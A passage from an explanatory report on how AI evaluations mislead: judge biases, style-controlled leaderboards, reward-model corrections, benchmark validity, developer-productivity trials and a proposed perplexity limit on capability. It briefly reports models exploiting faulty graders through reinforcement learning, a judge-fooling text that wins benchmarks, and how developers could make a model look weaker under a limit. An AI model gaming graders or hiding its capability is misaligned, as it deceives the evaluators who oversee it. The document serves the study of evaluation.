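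The extra support averaged 6.7 points across the four families. That wouldn't put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one, but it was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top ten from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a model as judge.

### Changing the comparison

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, so it can't favour either model.

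The rule also discards real preferences too weak to overcome the effect of order. For Awuni and colleagues' judges, it would turn more than half of the comparisons into ties. Randomising the order requires half as many judgements and, over many comparisons, puts each model first equally often.

Evaluators can also hide who wrote each answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict in either direction. Users can defeat this precaution by asking a model its name, so LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) strengthened a filter for such conversations in July 2025. These conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

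A model's writing style remains even when its name is hidden. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own model family. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. It is safer to use a judge from a family that isn't being compared.

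Evaluators can match lengths by telling every model how long its answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that this removes an ambiguity, because many requests don't make clear how long an answer the user wants. However, a model then gets no credit for working out the right length itself.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Soumik tested several remedies together on 400 comparisons that people had already judged. The judge reasoned step by step, scored each answer against five criteria, and assessed each pair of answers in both orders. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant.

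Another approach is to score correctness and presentation separately. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, recommended this after finding that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. But separate scores don't necessarily make the judge more accurate. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges about one criterion at a time instead of all the criteria together, agreement with people hardly changed. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, asking separately lowered the agreement score by 3.0 points.

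The explanations were also a poor guide to whether a verdict was right. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read explanations without seeing the answers and say which answer each explanation favoured. When a judge disagreed with the human annotator, 87% of its explanations clearly supported its own verdict. A reader who checked only whether the explanation fit the verdict would have accepted most of these mistakes.

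### Adjusting the score

Statistical adjustment leaves the votes as they are and estimates how much style contributed to them. It usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

The odds that A wins are therefore *s*_A / *s*_B. If *β* is the logarithm of *s*, the logarithm of the odds is *β*_A − *β*_B, which gives

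P(A beats B) = *σ*(*β*_A − *β*_B), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

is the logistic function. To allow for style, the analyst adds a term for the difference in a feature *x*, such as length:

P(A beats B) = *σ*(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*(*x*_A − *x*_B)).

The analyst finds the strengths and the coefficient *γ* that make the recorded votes most probable, then sets the style difference to zero and reports *σ*(*β*_A − *β*_B).

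Suppose A is stronger than B by 0.2, and its longer answers add another 0.5. A's raw win rate is *σ*(0.7), or 67%. Without the length term it is *σ*(0.2), or 55%, so most of A's apparent lead comes from length.

The length effect of 0.5 can be estimated from the votes only if A's answers aren't always longer. A's win rate is 67% when its answer is longer and *σ*(0.2 − 0.5), or 43%, when its answer is shorter by the same margin. These win rates correspond to log-odds of 0.7 and −0.3. The strength gap is their midpoint, 0.2, and the length effect is half the distance between them, 0.5. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the 67% win rate would fit a strength gap of 0.7 and no length effect equally well.

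### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a length term for each model and a difficulty term for each instruction. The length term levels off, so an answer that is already much longer than its rival gains little from extra length.

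The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues got better evidence by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's range narrowed less, from 9.2% to 24.4% before adjustment to 18.2% to 30.3% after.

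Models with short answers gained the most on the leaderboard. A 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. But developers could still influence the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena. It adjusted for answer length and the numbers of Markdown headings, lists and bold elements. It measured each difference relative to the two answers' total, so a difference of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

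Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. On LMSYS's scale, one unit of extra length would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. The table shows how four models' ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for Markdown | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
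| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Style adjustment has since become routine. Scale AI's leaderboard adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time, and these adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth in September 2025. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of the site's text leaderboard on 28 October 2026.

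A coefficient estimated for one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it returned to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores for its web search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

### When length carries content

A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The regression can't separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of the explanation, so it may count real quality as style.

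If 0.2 of the 0.5 length effect in the example above came from useful content, A's real advantage is 0.4, and it should win 60% of the time. The raw rate of 67% is then too high, and the adjusted rate of 55% is too low.

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time may have the same fault. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated waiting with careful work. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, and in Scale AI's data they also did better on harder prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons this way from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may have been a penalty for better reasoning.

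Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit over-adjustment by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to length and raises the model's score. With GPT-4's answers, this trick produced an adjusted win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

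For these reasons, an adjusted score shouldn't replace the raw one. The raw score describes which answers people chose, and the adjusted score estimates which they would have chosen if the styles had matched. A large gap between the two is a reason to read some of the answers.

### Style that the formula leaves out

The formula can adjust only for measured features, and it partly attributes the effects of missing features to the ones it includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

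The first version of Arena's style control did not adjust for tone. *Sentiment Control*, which Arena published in 2025, used a language model to classify each answer's tone and also counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for these features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, whose answers were more restrained.

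The Llama 4 entry had already caused a dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly released version and changed its policies. Adjusting for tone can reduce such a model's advantage, but a developer can always look for another unmeasured feature that voters like.

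An adjustment can also raise the score of an entry that exploits a flaw in the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one uninformative text, designed to mislead the judge, as the answer to every AlpacaEval question. Controlling for length raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

Removing style also doesn't make a judge better at recognising substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. If a judge misses a false statement, its verdict will be wrong even when both answers have the same length and format.

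### Correcting a reward model

Remaining bias matters more when the judge is a reward model, because training will push an assistant towards whatever the reward model still overrates. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five surface features that software can count, including paragraphs and exclamation marks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that a correction can make bias worse. In one test, it raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

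*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on pairs of answers that software had rewritten to change one feature, such as length or jargon. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases before retraining and 45.2% after. People preferred it in 33.7% of cases, so retraining closed a little over half of the gap.

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the average confidence it expressed rose from 80% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed both changes. The penalty probably discouraged the model from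 using words to express doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published length correction. Across answers to many questions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, four leading reward models tended to score shorter ones higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. The second result matters more because training uses the reward model to compare answers to the same question.

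They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or harms quality, because the outcome depends on the answers the assistant gives after training, which may be unlike those in the test set. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring correctness, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out a shifted bias.

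### Edits that change only the style

The most direct way to check an adjustment is to change an answer's style, keep its content, and ask the judge to compare the two versions in both orders. In the worked example, the regression estimated the effect of one unit of length at 0.5, so an answer padded by one unit should beat the original *σ*(0.5), or 62%, of the time.

Suppose the padded version wins only 57% of 1,000 comparisons. The margin of error is about three points, so a true win rate of 62% is unlikely. A 57% win rate is an effect of about 0.3 in log-odds, which suggests that the other 0.2 came from something that usually accompanies length, such as useful content. Subtracting 0.3 from A's original log-odds of 0.7 leaves 0.4, or a 60% win rate.

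A person should also check that the padding adds no facts and that removing the formatting doesn't make a table or a list of steps harder to follow. If a language model does the rewriting, it may leave traces of its own style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* dealt with this by having a model rewrite the answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. It compared these two versions, so the model had rewritten both.

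Evaluators also need the opposite edit, which introduces a mistake but keeps the length and format. A judge that ignores style may also ignore mistakes. For example, a judge that rates every pair a tie would pass the padding test.

Real answers can supplement the edited ones. The hard setting of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, uses pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a similar test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would do very well on both tests, so developers should also test reward models on pairs where the longer answer is better.

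## Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

A benchmark's scores may be a poor guide to how well a model will do at work, even if the model hasn't seen the questions, the answer key is correct and the judge ignores length. Checking this requires comparing the scores with results outside the test, which most benchmark builders don't do.

### What benchmark builders report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading research conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, found 2,189 candidates, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

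For each paper, the reviewers noted what the benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, and how it scored the answers. GSM8K, for example, was meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems and checks whether the final answer matches the key exactly.

| What the builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Took all their questions from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
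| Took some of their questions from such data | 27.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

When the builders gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. Benchmarks for "harmlessness" often have this problem because people disagree about what counts as harm.

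Convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are easy to obtain, can make a benchmark score misleading. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles numbers that are hard to work with by hand.

The lack of statistical tests matters most when scores are close. Suppose one model scores 80% on a 500-question test and another scores 78%. If their errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for the first model's lead runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the second model could be the better one.

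Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse models' errors, and justify their claim about what the score measures.

They applied this list to GSM8K and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They would have added a canary string, a private set of questions and an analysis of errors. They also wanted a clearer argument for treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the problems also test reading comprehension.

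The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The review covers what builders wrote, so a benchmark whose builders never justified it might still predict results in use well.

### Separating ability from model size

Psychologists deal with imperfect tests by giving people several and studying how the scores correlate. The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adapts this approach to language models. Kearns also co-wrote the 445-benchmark review.

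In the usual statistical model, each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so fitting this model to their scores may produce one general ability that is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns suspects that this happened in a study by Ilić and Gignac, who reported an "Artificial General Ability" that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

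Kearns's structured capabilities model therefore includes size. In its simplest form, with one ability, a model *j* with *n* parameters has

ability*ⱼ* = *w* log *nⱼ* + *εⱼ*

and its score on a test is

score*ⱼ* = *L* × ability*ⱼ* + *eⱼ*.

Here *w* is how strongly ability rises with size, and *ε* is how far a model is above or below the ability expected for its size. *L* is how much the test depends on the ability, and *e* is error specific to the test, such as error from confusing instructions. Any difference in ability between two models of the same size comes from *ε*.

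Kearns also allowed for the fact that scores can't rise in a straight line forever. If random guessing earns a score of *c*, the expected score follows the curve

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(*x* − *β*))),

where *x* is ability, *β* is the test's difficulty and *α* sets how steeply scores rise. On a four-option test, *c* is 25%, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 62.5%.

Kearns fitted the structured model to results from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. An ordinary linear analysis that left out model size found one ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. The structured model found three substantial abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant ability was an illusion created by model size.

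The results only partly support that conclusion. A version with the curve but without the size term also found three main abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant ability. Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but it slightly worsened the others.

In a second experiment, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how scores on that task related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that ignores test-specific error and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

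The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The improvement over predicting from size is much more convincing, because the structured model did better on all 19 tasks. But the experiment only used scores on some sets of multiple-choice puzzles to predict scores on another set in the same collection. It didn't test whether the estimated abilities predict anything about work.

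### The case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Yet researchers made progress by competing on them, and Hardt wants to explain why. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models. Changing the data often changes the models' accuracy but often leaves their ranking the same.

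The new ImageNet test set described earlier is good evidence for this. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that every model lost accuracy on the new photographs, but few changed rank by much.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
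| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

For each point models gained on the original test, they gained about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had only been tuning their models to the original test images, later models should have gained less on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the corresponding gain was about 1.7 points.

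Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much larger change by building a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, but with unrelated classes. They took the images from the web by matching captions, and nobody checked the labels. They trained six well-known network designs from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The best accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each improved on the earlier designs by a similar amount.

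Salaudeen and Hardt use a thought experiment to explain why the ranking of models can be more stable than their measured accuracy. Suppose a builder replaces 40% of a test's labels with random ones from 1,000 classes. A model that scored 80% now scores about 48%, and one that scored 70% scores about 42%. Both scores are now far below the models' actual accuracy, but the better model still scores higher.

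The ImageNot result is a strong defence of benchmarks for a researcher choosing which design to develop, and it doesn't require a precise definition of "image recognition". The defence is weaker for models with similar accuracy, because the six ImageNot designs spanned about a decade of progress and large gaps separated many of them. In the ImageNet replication, the model in fourth place moved to first, although the two leading models in the table had the same accuracy on the new images to one decimal place. Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained every design on the new data, so their result is about designs, whereas someone buying a trained model needs to know whether that model will work on new data.

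Hardt expects rankings of language models to be less stable. Developers train them on different and often secret data, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training text resembled the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it.

When a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change which of two stronger models comes first. Suppose a leaderboard averages models' ranks over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them, so A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then a weaker model C joins, placing between B and A on the two tasks B won and last on the other three. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks first.

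| Model | Rank on tasks 1 to 3 | Rank on tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

### Better is not the same as good enough

Even a stable ranking doesn't show that the top model is safe or useful enough. Suppose a hospital compares three models that read prescriptions. The ranking is the same whether they misread 1, 2 and 3 prescriptions in every 10,000 or 1, 2 and 3 in every ten. The hospital shouldn't use any of them in the second case, and it can find that out only by measuring their error rates on its own prescriptions.

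The model with the best average score may also make the most dangerous mistakes. For example, a model that misreads fewer prescriptions overall might get more doses wrong by a factor of ten. Similarly, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that policymakers can use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting model only if the benchmark's scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

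Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion first, then the assumptions that would connect it to the score, and then the evidence for each assumption. If the evidence is weak, the conclusion should be narrower. Concluding that model A will save programmers time requires many more assumptions than concluding that it beat model B on a particular test. Researchers have begun to test directly whether models save programmers time.

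### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, the best models could solve roughly half of the tasks on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified without help. From February to June of that year, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

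In a study by METR (2025), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The benchmark scores and the developers' impressions were both poor guides to the result. METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

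METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

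Becker and colleagues don't trust these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record. METR (2026) describes the central estimate as "likely a bad proxy" for AI's real effect on these developers.

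In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and cuts the other 30 to half an hour each, so the total time falls from 200 hours to 155, or by 22.5%. If the developer keeps 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is only 9.4%.

An outside analysis of the second trial's data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers held back may have had even larger gains, but no analysis of the submitted tasks can measure those gains.

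METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI and the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot measures a newer model's advantage over an older one on a single task, so its result can't be compared with the earlier estimates.

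Surveys give higher figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. The median estimate of how much the value of their work had changed was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial.

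### Passing the tests and getting merged

A benchmark score might mislead a software team for reasons other than speed. Developers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or send back for more work. SWE-bench's tests fail some correct code, and they may also pass code that a maintainer would not accept.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They weren't told which changes were AI-written.

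The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their test pass rates. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

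Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change as a good human one. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This probably made little difference, because when the maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

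Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', a difference that wouldn't show up in a ranking based on tests alone.

The models had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work, so the gap doesn't mean that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

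Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison. This score should be closer to what a software team needs than a test score is. But a maintainer can merge a well-written feature that nobody uses, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean the software had become more useful.

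### More code, but not as many releases

Studies of whole firms can follow AI-written code further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise.

The steady reversal rate is good evidence that developers didn't meet the firm's output target by submitting a lot of broken code. It is weaker evidence that they did twice as much useful work, because a developer can turn one pull request into two by splitting it. A steady rate also means more reversals in total when the number of changes grows. If 3% are reversed, 1,000 changes lead to 30 reversals and 2,000 lead to 60.

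Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone who measured only the code would conclude that AI had nearly tripled output. The releases show a useful but much smaller gain, and the download figures might lead someone to doubt that users gained much.

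Code review may explain part of the difference. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, estimated the effects of AI tools using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output did. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

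Suppose a team writes 100 changes a month and its reviewers can review 130. If AI lets the team write 280 changes, coding activity rises by 180%, but releases can rise by only 30%. Until the team found a faster way to review, models with higher benchmark scores would not increase releases further, even if the benchmarks measured coding ability perfectly.

| Outcome | Result with AI | What the measure leaves out |
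|---|---|---|
| Time per task, early 2025 | 19% longer | The effect of newer tools |
| Time per task, late 2025 | 4% to 18% shorter, but uncertain | Tasks that developers held back |
| Developers' own estimate of their speed | 3 times as fast | Any check on their memory |
| Pull requests per developer | Doubled | The size and value of each change |
| Share of pull requests reversed | No rise | Faults that nobody noticed |
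| Coding activity | Up by as much as 180% | Whether the code reached users |
| Software releases | Up 30% | Whether anyone wanted them |
| Downloads | Did not rise to match | How much each user benefited |

The rows cover different studies, people and years, so the choice of outcome doesn't explain all the differences between them. The last three rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same research. Even downloads are an imperfect measure, because people have limited time to try new software and total downloads might hardly change even if every program improved.

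A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool should therefore choose the outcome it wants before looking at the results. Merged fixes may be a reasonable measure if the goal is to clear a backlog of small bugs, but a firm that wants more customers needs to count customers.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026, a dispute began over using a score to limit AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

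Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

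The measure needs no answer key or judge. It also changes smoothly as a model improves, whereas an exam can't measure further progress once a model scores 100%. Companies could also calculate it on the same private text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

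Companies want their models to look strong on an ordinary benchmark, but under a limit they would benefit from making them look weak. To illustrate this second objection, suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 every time, for a perplexity of 1.11. If its developer made all its predictions less confident, lowering that probability to 0.6, perplexity would rise to 1.67. The model would still rank the same token first and could be just as capable. An inspector with full access to the model could detect this change by restoring the confidence. It would be harder to detect that the developer had left text like the test passages out of the training data.

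The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way. That would be a troubling side effect, because models have also learned to exploit faulty graders through reinforcement learning.

A limit based on perplexity has to correspond to some absolute level of ability or danger, so Hardt's defence of rankings wouldn't justify it even if perplexity ranked every model correctly. The level that a given perplexity corresponds to could shift whenever companies found a better way to train models after pretraining. Companies could measure the shift by taking models with the same perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing them on the dangerous tasks that the limit is supposed to control.
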